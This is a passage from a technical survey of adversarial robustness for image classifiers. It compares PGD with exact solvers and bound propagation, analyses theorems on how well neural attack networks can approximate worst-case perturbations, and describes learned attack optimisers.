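Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, found a real network on which restarts failed badly. Their attack uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions where its scores are linear. Within one region, finding the misclassified point closest to the clean image is a convex problem that a solver can handle reliably. Solving it in every region would give the exact answer, but there are too many regions. The attack therefore starts from an adversarial example some distance from the clean image, samples a point near that example, and solves the problem in the region around the sampled point. It keeps any closer adversarial example and repeats. On MNIST, Croce and colleagues allowed up to 500 regions from each of five starting points.

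They compared the region-by-region attack with PGD on the first 500 MNIST test images, using 40 PGD steps per run and up to 10,000 random starts. One of the classifiers had been adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, and they attacked it in the ℓ2 ball of radius 2. Its accuracy was 98.4% on clean images, 81.2% after a single run of PGD, 53.6% after 10,000 restarts, and 3.2% after the region-by-region attack. At least 252 of the 500 images therefore had adversarial examples within the ball that 10,000 restarts did not find. If even 1 in 1,000 starts had succeeded on one of these images, the probability of all 10,000 failing would have been only about 1 in 22,000.

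PGD could have failed because of local maxima, regions where the gradient is close to zero, or an unsuitable step size, and the result doesn't show which. The result also comes from an unusual case, in which the classifier was trained against attacks in one norm and tested against attacks in another. For an MNIST classifier with ordinary training, PGD and the region-by-region attack gave almost the same accuracies at most radii. The region-by-region attack can also miss the worst perturbation. On a classifier trained against ℓ2 attacks, it left an accuracy of 41.6% at radius 2.5, while PGD with 10,000 restarts left 36.6%.

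### How an exact solver works

An attack's failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists, but an exact solver can prove this. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built such a solver for networks made of linear layers and ReLU units. It checks whether any point in the ℓ∞ cube gives a wrong class a higher score than the true class.

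Mixed integer programming deals with linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The linear layers of a network fit this form directly. A ReLU unit, y = max(z, 0), needs one extra variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the unit is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

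Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = z. Once the solver has fixed a for every unit, only linear inequalities remain, which are easy to solve. The problem is hard because the number of combinations doubles with every unit whose state is uncertain.

Many units have only one possible state inside a small ball. Consider a unit with z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 and a clean input at the origin. For δ = 0.1, z lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the unit is always on and needs no extra variable. For δ = 0.2, z lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so the solver has to consider both states. Tjeng and colleagues first calculate rough limits, then spend more time tightening them only for units whose state is still uncertain.

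A tiny network shows the whole procedure. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). The wrong class's lead over the true class is the sum of the two units minus 1.5. When x is zero or positive, the second unit is 0, so the lead is x − 1.5, which is at most −0.5. The same limit holds when x is negative, so the solver has covered every case and shown that the wrong class never wins.

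### What PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their solver on the same networks. For the five networks below, the solver determined for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images whether a successful attack exists, so the error in the fourth column is exact. Perturbations are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the proportion of successful attacks that PGD missed among images the network classified correctly before any attack.

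| Network and radius δ | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Convolutional, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| Fully connected, 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

The four convolutional networks share one architecture, but each was trained against the radius in its row, using a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. The fully connected network was trained on PGD perturbations. PGD came within one percentage point of the exact error at radius 0.1 but fell almost ten points short at 0.4.

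PGD mostly missed adversarial examples near the edge of the cube. Tjeng and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that fooled the network on each image, then ran PGD from one random start. It nearly always succeeded when that perturbation was much smaller than δ, but its success rate fell sharply as the perturbation's size approached δ. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of some adversarial example, and that basins tend to be larger when the adversarial region is larger. A basin and its adversarial region can still differ a lot in size. In the one-dimensional counterexample, if the classifier fails once the loss exceeds 1, only the last 3% of the interval is adversarial, but 45% of starts lead there.

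Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this pattern to make a classifier look more robust than it is, by training it so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the ball. The error measured with PGD would then be low, even though an exact solver would show it to be high.

These figures count wrong answers, whereas the worst-case perturbation is defined by the loss. With more than two classes, a right answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one. If the true class has a probability of 0.2 and nine others share the rest equally, the answer is right and the cross-entropy loss is 1.61. If the true class has a probability of 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. PGD could therefore miss an adversarial example because it had found a point with a higher loss. It could also find one adversarial example but miss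 another with a far higher loss. The exact error rates show that PGD misses some adversarial examples, but they don't measure how far its loss falls below the maximum.

### Upper bounds on the worst-case loss

A cheaper kind of proof does apply to the loss. Instead of finding the maximum, it calculates a ceiling that no point in the ball can exceed. If U is such a ceiling, then

F(x + λ_PGD) ≤ F(x + λ*) ≤ U,

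so PGD's shortfall is at most U − F(x + λ_PGD). The simplest ceiling comes from the slope. If a loss of one variable never changes faster than L, it can't rise by more than Lδ. In the counterexample L is about 3.02, so the ceiling is also about 3.02, compared with a true maximum of 1.17. This is valid but very loose.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss by carrying ranges of possible values through the network. A linear layer with weights W and offset b changes the ranges' centres from m to Wm + b and their half-widths from r to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit acts on the two ends of its range. The upper bound is the cross-entropy loss calculated from the lowest score in the true class's output range and the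 highest score in every other class's range.

The ranges become too wide because the method treats each unit separately. In the tiny network above, each hidden unit can reach 1, so the method allows their sum to reach 2 and the wrong class to lead by 0.5. But only one unit can be on at a time, so the lead never exceeds −0.5. With two classes the loss is ln(1 + exp(lead)), which gives a ceiling of 0.97 when the true maximum is 0.47. Someone who had only the ceiling and a PGD result of 0.47 could tell that PGD was at most 0.50 short of the maximum, but not that it had found it.

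Gowal and colleagues tightened the ceilings by including them in the training loss, so that the network adapted to the bounding method. They then tested the networks with 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starts, and calculated a proven upper limit on the error. For every dataset except downscaled ImageNet, they calculated this limit with the mixed integer formulation of Tjeng and colleagues, allowing up to ten minutes per image.

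| Data | Radius δ (ℓ∞) | Error under PGD | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 65.23% | 67.96% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 32.46% | 37.60% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 90.88% | 93.87% |

The exact error lies between the last two columns. Part of each interval comes from attacks that PGD missed, and the rest comes from images on which the solver ran out of time, which Gowal and colleagues counted as vulnerable. They give an example of a miss for a handwritten eight, with a radius of 0.1. The network still classified the image as an eight under the strongest perturbation that PGD found, again with 200 steps and 10 restarts, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

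Classifiers trained on PGD perturbations were much harder to check. One had an error of only 5.52% under PGD on MNIST at radius 0.4, about half that of the network in the table, but Gowal and colleagues could not prove that its worst-case error was below 100%. It may have been the more robust of the two, but the only evidence for that came from PGD, which can miss perturbations that cause errors.

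### Why exact answers stop at small networks

Croce and colleagues describe the search for the smallest adversarial perturbation as NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones. A short construction shows that finding the highest output of a ReLU network in a cube is also NP-hard.

Take a puzzle with a number of on/off switches and m conditions, each of the form "A is on, or B is on, or C is off". Deciding whether some setting meets all m conditions is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Now let each switch be an input a, b or c between 0 (off) and 1 (on), so that the allowed inputs form a cube with centre 0.5 and δ = 0.5. For the condition above, add

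1 − max(0, c − a − b)

to the network's output. With the switches fully on or off, this is 1 if the setting meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. To discourage values in between, subtract a − max(0, 2a − 1) for every switch, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive elsewhere. The output can reach m only if every switch is fully on or off and every condition holds. Anyone who could find the exact maximum of this network, which has just one hidden layer, could therefore solve the puzzle.

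NP-hardness is about the worst case, and some large networks are easy to check. Tjeng and colleagues found that the time to check a network depended much more on its number of uncertain ReLU units than on its total number of units. They tested two networks with the same 4,804 units at radius 0.1. The network trained on a proven bound averaged 121 uncertain units per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the one trained on PGD perturbations averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. For a fully connected network with only 500 units, of which 298 were uncertain on average, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 16% of the images, so it could only narrow the exact error to between 14.36% and 30.81%.

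Their largest network had 107,496 units, of which about 1,900 were uncertain for an average image. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images, but the network misclassified 73% of the CIFAR-10 test images before any attack. Gowal and colleagues found an exact solver too slow for the ImageNet classifier in the table above, which had 1.8 million hidden units, so they relied on the ranges alone. The measured gaps therefore come mostly from small networks or networks trained to be easy to check, and PGD may do better or worse on other networks.

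Exact checking is also easy when the input has very few coordinates, however large the network is. For two coordinates and δ = 0.2, a grid with a spacing of 0.001 covers the square with 401 × 401 = 160,801 points, which a computer can evaluate in moments. If the absolute values of the two slopes never add up to more than L, the best grid point is at most 0.0005L below the true maximum. With 784 pixels, even a grid with two values per pixel would have 2⁷⁸⁴ points, too many to evaluate. Haldar and Song used PGD as the baseline in their two-coordinate classification experiments, where a grid could have supplied the worst-case perturbation almost exactly.

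## What a neural network can represent and learn of the best attack

Two nearly identical inputs can have opposite worst-case perturbations. A separate search for each input handles this easily, but an attack network computes a continuous function of the input, so its output has to pass through every value in between as the input changes from one to the other. Haldar and Song's remaining theorems concern how large a network must be, and how much data it needs, to come close to the best attack despite this.

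### When one function can match every pointwise attack

Choosing one worst-case perturbation for each input always defines a function. But if several perturbations tie and the choice among them is arbitrary, the function might be too irregular to have an average loss. A function regular enough to average is called measurable. Weigand and colleagues rely on a theorem that guarantees the ties can be broken in a way that makes the function measurable, provided the loss is continuous in the perturbation.

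Another theorem, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states for minimisation, then closes the gap between functions and pointwise attacks. For maximisation it reads

sup E[L(f(x + λ(x, y)), y)] = E[max L(f(x + λ), y)],

where the left side is the least upper bound over all functions in the family, and the right side averages the worst-case losses. The family must be decomposable, which roughly means that one can cut two allowed functions along any border, join a piece of each, and still have an allowed function. Neural networks fail this condition because the join usually creates a jump. Their best average loss can therefore fall short of the right side.

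An example shows how much the family matters. Let F(x) = x₁ + x₂², with δ = 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm and x₂ uniform on [−1, 1]. The best change to x₁ is always +0.2. The best change to x₂ is +0.2 when x₂ is positive and −0.2 when it is negative, which moves x₂ further from zero. This rule raises the average of x₂² by 0.24. The best constant change raises it by only 0.04, and the linear rule λ₂ = 0.2x₂ raises it by about 0.147.

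### The cost of averaging across a jump

At x₂ = 0 in this example, the perturbations +0.2 and −0.2 are both optimal, since each raises x₂² from 0 to 0.04. A network that averages them outputs 0, which leaves x₂² at 0, the worst possible result for the attack.

A continuous function that gets both sides right must output 0 somewhere between −0.2 and +0.2. If it does so at x₂ = a, the loss there is 0.04 + 0.4|a| below the maximum, so moving the crossing away from the true border only widens the gap. Near the border, picking the wrong side lowers the loss much less than averaging does. At x₂ = 0.01, a change of −0.2 leaves the loss 0.008 below the maximum, while a change of 0 leaves it 0.044 below.

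Fortunately the crossing can be very narrow. Two ReLU units are enough to compute

λ₂ = −0.2 + 20·max(x₂ + 0.01, 0) − 20·max(x₂ − 0.01, 0),

which equals −0.2 below x₂ = −0.01, rises in a straight line, and equals +0.2 above x₂ = 0.01. Only 1% of inputs fall in the strip between. They lose about 0.027 each on average, so the loss averaged over all inputs is just 0.00027 below the best possible. Doubling the two weights of 20 and halving the two offsets would halve the strip without any extra units. A continuous function can therefore come as close as one likes to the best average, but never reach it.

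This holds well beyond the example. Any measurable attack function equals a continuous function on all but an arbitrarily small share of inputs, and a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. Networks can therefore get arbitrarily close to the average worst-case loss if the loss is continuous and bounded. The best attack doesn't have to be smooth, but we can't tell from this argument how large the network has to be.

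The jump also affects the choice of training target. Amos lists non-unique solutions as a weakness of training a network to copy precomputed solutions. If the reference attack returns +0.2 for some inputs near the border and −0.2 for their neighbours, the output that minimizes the mean squared distance from both is close to 0. Scoring the network by the loss instead does not favour averaging in this way.

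### Where the jumps are

Berge's maximum theorem describes how the solution of an optimisation problem changes with the problem. *Learning based convex approximation for constrained parametric optimization* (2025) applies the theorem to networks that learn to output such solutions. If the loss is continuous and the ball of allowed inputs moves with the clean input, the theorem implies that the worst-case loss varies continuously with the clean input. The worst-case perturbation can jump only where two or more perturbations tie for the highest loss.

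The end point of projected gradient flow has neither property. In the one-dimensional counterexample to Theorem 2.1, F(x) = u² + 0.5u³ with u = x − 0.1 and δ = 1, the worst-case perturbation jumps from −1 to +1 as the clean input increases past about −0.233, where both perturbations give a loss of 0.593. The flow instead changes direction at 0.1, where the loss has its minimum, and the loss it reaches jumps there from 0.5 to 1.5. For every clean input between −0.233 and 0.1, the flow ends at a perturbation of −1, although the worst case is +1.

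An attack network that reproduced the flow perfectly would therefore jump in the wrong place. Haldar and Song argue that the flow's end point is piecewise smooth, then rely on Theorem 2.1, which is false, to treat the best attack function as piecewise smooth too. The best attack may well be piecewise smooth for most smooth losses, with one piece for each peak that can be the highest in the ball, but this needs a separate argument.

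### Lemma 2.2 and smoothness inside a basin

Haldar and Song use the unprojected gradient flow to divide the input space into pieces called basins. A basin contains all the inputs from which that flow reaches the same critical point. They state in Lemma 2.2 that if ∇F has k continuous derivatives inside the basins, then so does the perturbation produced by the projected flow. Jumps and kinks could then occur only on the borders between basins.

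The proof uses the standard result that the position of a differential equation's path after any fixed time depends smoothly on where the path started. But the attack is the limit of the path as time goes to infinity, and a limit of smooth functions need not be smooth. For example, the functions x, x², x³ and so on are all smooth between 0 and 1, but their limit is 0 for x below 1 and 1 at x = 1.

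This can happen to the attack in the middle of a basin. Let

F(x) = 4x₁ − x₁² + (1 − x₁)x₂²,

with δ = 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm and a clean input of (0, s), where s is close to zero. The only peak is at (2, 0), and the saddle points are far away at about (1, 1.41) and (1, −1.41). Without the projection, x₂ first drifts away from zero, but once x₁ passes 1 it turns back, and the path ends at the peak for every small s. All these inputs lie in the same basin.

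The projected flow stops x₁ at 0.2, before it gets that far, and there x₂ still moves away from zero at a rate of 1.6x₂. The perturbation ends at (0.2, 0.2) if s is positive and at (0.2, −0.2) if s is negative. The attack therefore jumps at s = 0, in the interior of the basin, even though F is a polynomial and therefore smooth. The jump appears only in the limit of infinite time, because the path takes longer to leave the border as s approaches 0. It takes about 3.3 units of time for s = 0.001 and 7.6 for s = 0.000001.

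Kinks can also occur inside a basin. In the one-dimensional example, all clean inputs to the left of 0.1 flow towards the peak at −1.233. For inputs between −0.233 and 0.1, the peak is outside the ball, so the perturbation is −1. For inputs below −0.233, the peak is inside the ball, so the perturbation moves the input exactly to the peak and shrinks as the clean input gets closer to it. The graph of the perturbation therefore has a kink at −0.233.

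Both examples still allow a function that is smooth in pieces, since one can add borders wherever the jumps and kinks are. But the basins don't determine those borders, nor does the smoothness of F determine how smooth the attack is near them. The lemma doesn't apply to the classifiers in Haldar and Song's experiments, because they use leaky ReLU units, whose kinks make ∇F discontinuous.

### How large the network has to be

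The theorems on size measure smoothness with a number ω. A Hölder function with ω = 1 changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. With ω = 2, its first derivatives have this property, and larger values of ω require more derivatives. A piecewise Hölder function satisfies such a condition on each piece of a partition of the input space, but may jump between pieces.

Haldar and Song put no limit on the number of pieces or the shape of the borders between them. Read literally, their definition includes an attack that adds 0.2 when the first coordinate is rational and subtracts 0.2 when it is irrational. This attack is constant on each of its two pieces, but every input lies on the border. The proof of Theorem 3.1 excludes such cases by assuming that the borders have at most D − 1 dimensions, where D is the number of input coordinates.

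With that assumption, the theorem says that a ReLU network with a number of weights of order

ε^(−d/ω)

can approximate a piecewise Hölder function to within ε in every coordinate, except on a set of inputs with probability of order ε^(1/ω). The number d is the dimension of the data. Covering the data with cubes of side γ takes roughly γ^(−d) cubes, so data on a curve have d = 1 even if each input has thousands of coordinates.

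The formula also follows from the cubes. In a cube of side γ, a Taylor polynomial approximates the function with an error proportional to γ^ω. An error of ε therefore requires cubes of side about ε^(1/ω), and covering the data takes about ε^(−d/ω) of them. The network computes one polynomial for each cube and combines them. The approximation can fail in cubes that touch a border, because one polynomial can't accurately approximate a jump, and those cubes make up the exceptional set.

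Conversely, Corollary 3.2 shows that with W weights (and a width of the same order), the error shrinks like W^(−ω/d) and the probability of the exceptional set like W^(−1/d). For ω = 2, reducing the error tenfold takes 10 times as many weights when d = 2 and 10¹⁰ times as many when d = 20. Halving the probability of the exceptional set takes 4 times as many weights when d = 2 and about a million times as many when d = 20. Extra smoothness doesn't improve this second rate, which depends only on d.

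These factors describe growth rather than actual sizes, because the formula leaves out constants that don't depend on ε but can depend heavily on D. The proof sorts the cubes into up to 5ᴰ groups, which is 25 for two coordinates and about 10⁵⁴⁸ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. So the result is more informative for Haldar and Song's two-coordinate experiments than for images.

*Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2017) makes better use of the borders between pieces. ReLU networks are continuous, so they cannot approximate a function to within ε everywhere across a jump. Petersen and Voigtlaender therefore measure the root-mean-square error. If the pieces and their borders both have smoothness β, on the order of ε^(−2(d−1)/β) weights are enough to bring this error down to ε, where d is the number of input coordinates.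 They also prove that no smaller order suffices for all such functions if each weight can be stored in a limited number of bits.

By their result, reducing the root-mean-square error tenfold takes 10 times as many weights for two coordinates and a smoothness of 2. Haldar and Song's construction would need about 10,000 times as many, because its error stays large throughout the exceptional set and dominates the average. Accepting large errors near the border is wasteful, since two units followed the narrow crossing exactly in the example above. But even the better rate is infeasible in high dimensions, where the same reduction in error takes 10¹⁹ times as many weights at d = 20.

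Petersen and Voigtlaender describe one way to avoid the dependence on d. If the function depends on the input only through k smooth features, k replaces d in their formula. The worst-case perturbation for linear regression is an extreme case, since it depends only on whether the prediction is above or below the true value, however many coordinates the input has. An attack network for an image classifier might benefit in the same way if the best perturbation depended on only a few features, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

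### Inputs close to a jump

The exceptional set matters only if inputs fall in it, so Haldar and Song first bound its volume. A border of D − 1 dimensions touches about γ^(−(D−1)) cubes, each with a volume of γᴰ, so their total volume is proportional to γ. They then treat the probability that an input falls in the set as proportional to the set's volume.

That is reasonable if the data fill the input space fairly evenly, but then d = D, and the theorem offers no advantage over counting all the coordinates. If d is smaller than D, the data lie on a set with no volume, so the volume of a region doesn't determine how likely an input is to fall in it. Suppose every input in the example F = x₁ + x₂² has x₂ = 0. The strip around the border then contains all the data, even though its volume is small. If the data instead lie along a line that crosses the border at a right angle, only a small share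 falls in the strip. The theorem needs an assumption that rules out cases like x₂ = 0, such as a limit on how many inputs lie within a given distance of a jump.

Training the classifier can make such an assumption harder to satisfy. In linear regression, the best attack reverses direction where the prediction error is zero, and training moves the errors towards zero. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the attack network needs the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to reverse direction. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 8% of the inputs fall in that range. For a better model with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 68% do. Classifiers may have the same problem to some extent, since a clean input is often near a minimum of the loss, where the best direction can reverse.

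### How much data the network needs

A large network is useful only if the data are enough to set its weights. Theorem 4.1 covers both the classifier and the attack. The attack part says that the average loss under the best attack function exceeds the average loss under the learned attack by an amount that shrinks faster than

n^(−2/(2+r)),

where n is the number of training examples. The number r can be anything above d/ω, provided that it also exceeds the same ratio for the classifier. The bound holds for all classifiers in the network class at once. For r = 1, a tenfold smaller gap takes about 32 times as much data, and for r = 10 it takes a million times as much.

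This gap uses the best attack function as its reference, so it is a stronger notion than the attack gap measured against PGD. The theorem also doesn't directly depend on the false Theorem 2.1, because it defines the best attack function by its average loss and not by the flow. The proof adapts a general theory that Metzger (2022) developed in *Adversarial Estimators* for problems in which some parameters maximise an average objective and others minimise it. On the attack side, its main assumptions are:

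- the best attack for every classifier belongs to a class of piecewise Hölder attacks, and this class is compact when distance means the largest difference on any input
- the loss changes at most in proportion to changes in the classifier and the attack
- the average loss falls below its maximum by at most a constant times the squared error of the attack, plus a term pᵃ with a = 2ω, where p is the probability of the inputs on which the approximation fails
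- training finds a network whose average loss on the sample is within a small, shrinking distance of the highest that any network of that size can reach

The compactness assumption contradicts the definition of the class. For every number c between 0 and 1, the class contains an attack that adds 0.2 to the first coordinate if it is above the border c and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. Any two of these attacks differ by 0.4 on some inputs, however close their borders are. A compact class can't contain infinitely many members that are all 0.4 apart. Fixing the borders in advance would remove the contradiction, but the best attack's borders move when the classifier changes. Measuring the average difference between attacks might work, since two attacks with nearby borders differ on few inputs, but Haldar and Song don't prove a version that uses this average.

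The squared-error condition fails even for a linear loss in the cube. With gradient (2, 1) and δ = 0.2, the best attack is (0.2, 0.2). Using (0.19, 0.2) on every input lowers the loss by 0.02, which is 200 times the squared error of 0.0001. Using (0.199, 0.2) lowers it by 0.002, which is 2,000 times the squared error. No constant multiple of the squared error bounds the drop in every case, because the loss is still rising when the perturbation reaches the face. The approximation part of the bound would then shrink like W^(−ω/d) instead of W^(−2ω/d). A network can avoid this shortfall by clipping its output at ±δ, but the condition has to hold for every attack in the class.

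The term for the exceptional set is also too small. In the example with two ReLU units, p is 0.01 and the average loss falls short by 0.00027. For ω = 2, the condition allows a shortfall of a constant times p⁴, and p⁴ is 10⁻⁸. Making the strip ten times narrower divides the shortfall by about 10 but divides p⁴ by 10,000, so again no constant is large enough for every strip width.

The rate in Theorem 4.1 is therefore unproven for attacks with movable jumps, though a similar rate may still hold. *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively* (2018) shows that deep networks learn piecewise smooth functions from data at the best possible worst-case rate, while the commonly used linear estimators are slower. This result is for ordinary regression, which is closer to copying ready-made perturbations than to maximising a loss, but it shows that jumps alone don't prevent a deep network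 from learning efficiently.

### Whether training finds the network

Even if a good attack network exists, the data may not be enough to identify it. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) prove in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* that algorithms using only a function's values at sample points can't in general match the accuracy that networks of a given size can achieve in theory. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) describes this as a gap between the rate in the number of weights and the rate in the number of samples.

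Three ReLU units can produce a spike that is zero outside an interval of width 0.005. If 100 samples are spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the whole spike can fit between two of them, and no algorithm could detect it from the samples. An attack network faces a similar limit. The loss and its gradient provide more information about each training input than a single target value would, but little about a small region that contains no training inputs.

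Haldar and Song's learning rate accounts for limited data. Their theorem allows the number of weights to grow like n^(r/(r+2)), more slowly than the sample size n. Ignoring constants, a million examples would allow about 100 weights at r = 1 and 100,000 at r = 10.

Even with enough data, neither theorem guarantees that gradient-based training will find the right weights. Theorem 3.1 shows only that they exist, and Theorem 4.1 assumes that training comes close to the highest average loss on the sample. Amos warns that scoring a network by the objective can leave it stuck in a local optimum. In the example F = x₁ + x₂², suppose an untrained network outputs λ₂ = 0.1 for every input. At x₂ = −0.05, the perturbed coordinate is 0.05, so training raises the output to +0.2. The square of the perturbed coordinate is then 0.0225, while an output of −0.2 would have made it 0.0625.

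That would certainly be the result if each input had its own adjustable output, as in a pointwise attack. In a network, inputs share weights, so training that moves the outputs for inputs with x₂ below −0.1 towards −0.2 may also move the output at −0.05 in that direction. In that case the network does better than a gradient search from the same starting point. Sharing weights can also make the attack worse by moving an output away from a value that was already right.

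Jumps cause a different problem when a solution map is part of the model being trained. *Integrated Conditional Estimation-Optimization* (2021) examines models that feed a prediction into an optimisation problem, and finds that jumps in the optimal solution seriously hamper gradient-based training. The solution is often piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined and cannot guide training. An attack network avoids this problem because its gradient passes through the classifier and the network itself, not through the ideal attack.

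## Building and training the attack network

The designer of an attack network has to decide what input the network takes, how to keep its output inside the ball, which loss to maximise, and whether to keep the classifier fixed during training.

### What the network receives

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) trained a direct generator, AttNet, to attack classifiers of handwritten digits. AttNet is a three-layer fully connected network with 300 ReLU units per layer, and it takes the pixels and the true label as input. Hamm and Mehra consider the label helpful but not necessary, which is plausible for digits because a network can usually predict the label from the pixels.

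The true value is harder to guess in regression, but Haldar and Song give their regression attack network only the input. Suppose the earlier linear model predicts 0.9 at the input (0.3, 0.3), and the true value is equally likely to be 1 or 0.8. With δ = 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm, an attack can move the prediction by 0.6 in either direction. An attacker who knows the true value always pushes the prediction away from it, which gives a squared error of 0.49. A network that receives only the input has to pick one direction for both cases, so the squared error is 0.49 half the time and 0.25 otherwise, an average of 0.37.

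Haldar and Song's attack network for classification has an encoder, shared by all classes, that turns the input into 100 numbers. Each class has its own decoder, which computes the perturbation's direction from these numbers, and its own scaler, which computes its length from the original input. The label selects which decoder and scaler to use. With two classes, the attack network has 17,106 adjustable parameters and the classifier has 6,797. Because the attack network is larger, any saving in computation over PGD comes from making one pass instead of many.

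AdvGAN is based on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. As Haldar and Song describe it, the generator receives a clean image and outputs a perturbation. Its training rewards perturbations that raise the classifier's loss and make the discriminator classify the perturbed image as real.

Haldar and Song treat AdvGAN as a special case of their framework by adding the discriminator's score to the loss. But the best discriminator depends on everything the generator produces, so the score of one perturbed image can change when the generator perturbs other images differently. Projected gradient flow needs a loss that depends on a single input, so their results about the flow don't apply to AdvGAN.

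Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, tried attack networks with different inputs on small colour photographs. Their plain attacker receives only the image, while their gradient attacker also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image, which doubles the input from three numbers per pixel to six. The networks consist of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, and keep the image at full resolution. A slimmer version that shrank the image along the way ran faster but trained less stably.

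The gradient depends on the true label, so the gradient attacker doesn't need the label as a separate input. The gradient also changes as soon as the classifier does, whereas the plain attacker can adapt only through further training. The gradient attacker can imitate FGSM by computing δ·tanh(c·∇F) with a large constant c, which gives nearly δ·sign(∇F). Jiang and colleagues report severe instability when they trained without the gradient, and the classifier they trained against the plain attacker had almost no resistance to PGD.

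The gradient attacker needs access to the classifier for every new input, so it is a white-box attack, while both AttNet and the network by Haldar and Song are semi-white-box.

### Learned optimisers

Jiang and colleagues also applied the gradient attacker twice with the same weights. Writing g for the network, the attack computes

λ⁰ = g(x, ∇F(x)), then λ¹ = Π(λ⁰ + g(x + λ⁰, ∇F(x + λ⁰))).

They stopped at two steps because training has to send gradients back through every step, which soon becomes expensive. (Their printed formula for Π takes the larger of |λᵢ| and δ in each coordinate, where it should take the smaller.)

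Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, used ten steps and a far smaller network. They started from the idea that PGD's fixed step size may not be the best choice. In one test, they replaced it with backtracking line search, which starts with a large step and halves it until the loss rises by enough. This lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained MNIST classifier from 87.33% to 86.09%. Line search is too slow for adversarial training because it calculates the loss repeatedly, so they trained a recurrent network to choose the steps.

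A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. For a single coordinate, let gᵗ be the gradient component at step t, hᵗ the hidden state and sᵗ the step. The update rule is

sᵗ = tanh(V·hᵗ)

hᵗ⁺¹ = tanh(U·gᵗ + W·hᵗ)

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + sᵗ),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The hidden state has ten numbers, so U and V contain ten weights each and W contains 100. These 120 weights are the whole network, because every coordinate of every image uses the same ones. A convolutional generator that Xiong and Hsieh used for comparison has 500,944.

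On the earlier loss F(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 5x₂², signed PGD steps kept overshooting the peak at x₂ = 0.1, but such a rule can settle near it. The gradient in x₂ is 1 − 10x₂. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at zero, with U = 1, W = 0 and V = 0.04. Then x₂ takes the values 0, 0, 0.030, 0.061, 0.085, 0.100 and 0.106, turns back, and is within 0.001 of the peak after ten steps. The steps get shorter as the gradient shrinks. The first step leaves x₂ at 0 because the printed formula uses the hidden state from before the latest gradient.

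Recurrent networks normally add a constant, called a bias, inside each tanh. Xiong and Hsieh left the biases out because a bias would keep pushing a coordinate after it had reached a peak. In the example, adding 0.01 inside the tanh that computes the step would move the resting point from 0.1 to about 0.126. Leaving out the biases also makes the rule symmetric, so reversing every gradient reverses every step.

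Xiong and Hsieh train this rule to raise the sum of t·F(xᵗ) over the ten steps. The last step has the largest weight, 18% of the total, but raising the loss early also increases the sum.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) built a similar optimiser for testing already trained classifiers in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*. They used a long short-term memory network, a recurrent network with extra controls over what the hidden state keeps. It outputs a direction dᵗ, which they multiply by a set step size. To stabilise training, they subtract 0.1·‖dᵗ − sign(∇F)‖₂² from the objective at each step. This penalty keeps the direction close to PGD's signed step unless a different direction raises the loss enough to outweigh it.

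An optimiser trained on some classifiers may do less well on others, so their full method, MAMA, rehearses this change during training. In each round it splits four known classifiers into three for training and one for testing. It calculates the weights φ′ that one gradient step on the three training classifiers would produce from the current weights φ. Then it updates φ to increase

J_train(φ) + J_test(φ′),

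where J is the training objective on each group. The second term favours changes that also improve the attack on a classifier that the trial step did not use.

### Keeping the perturbation inside the ball

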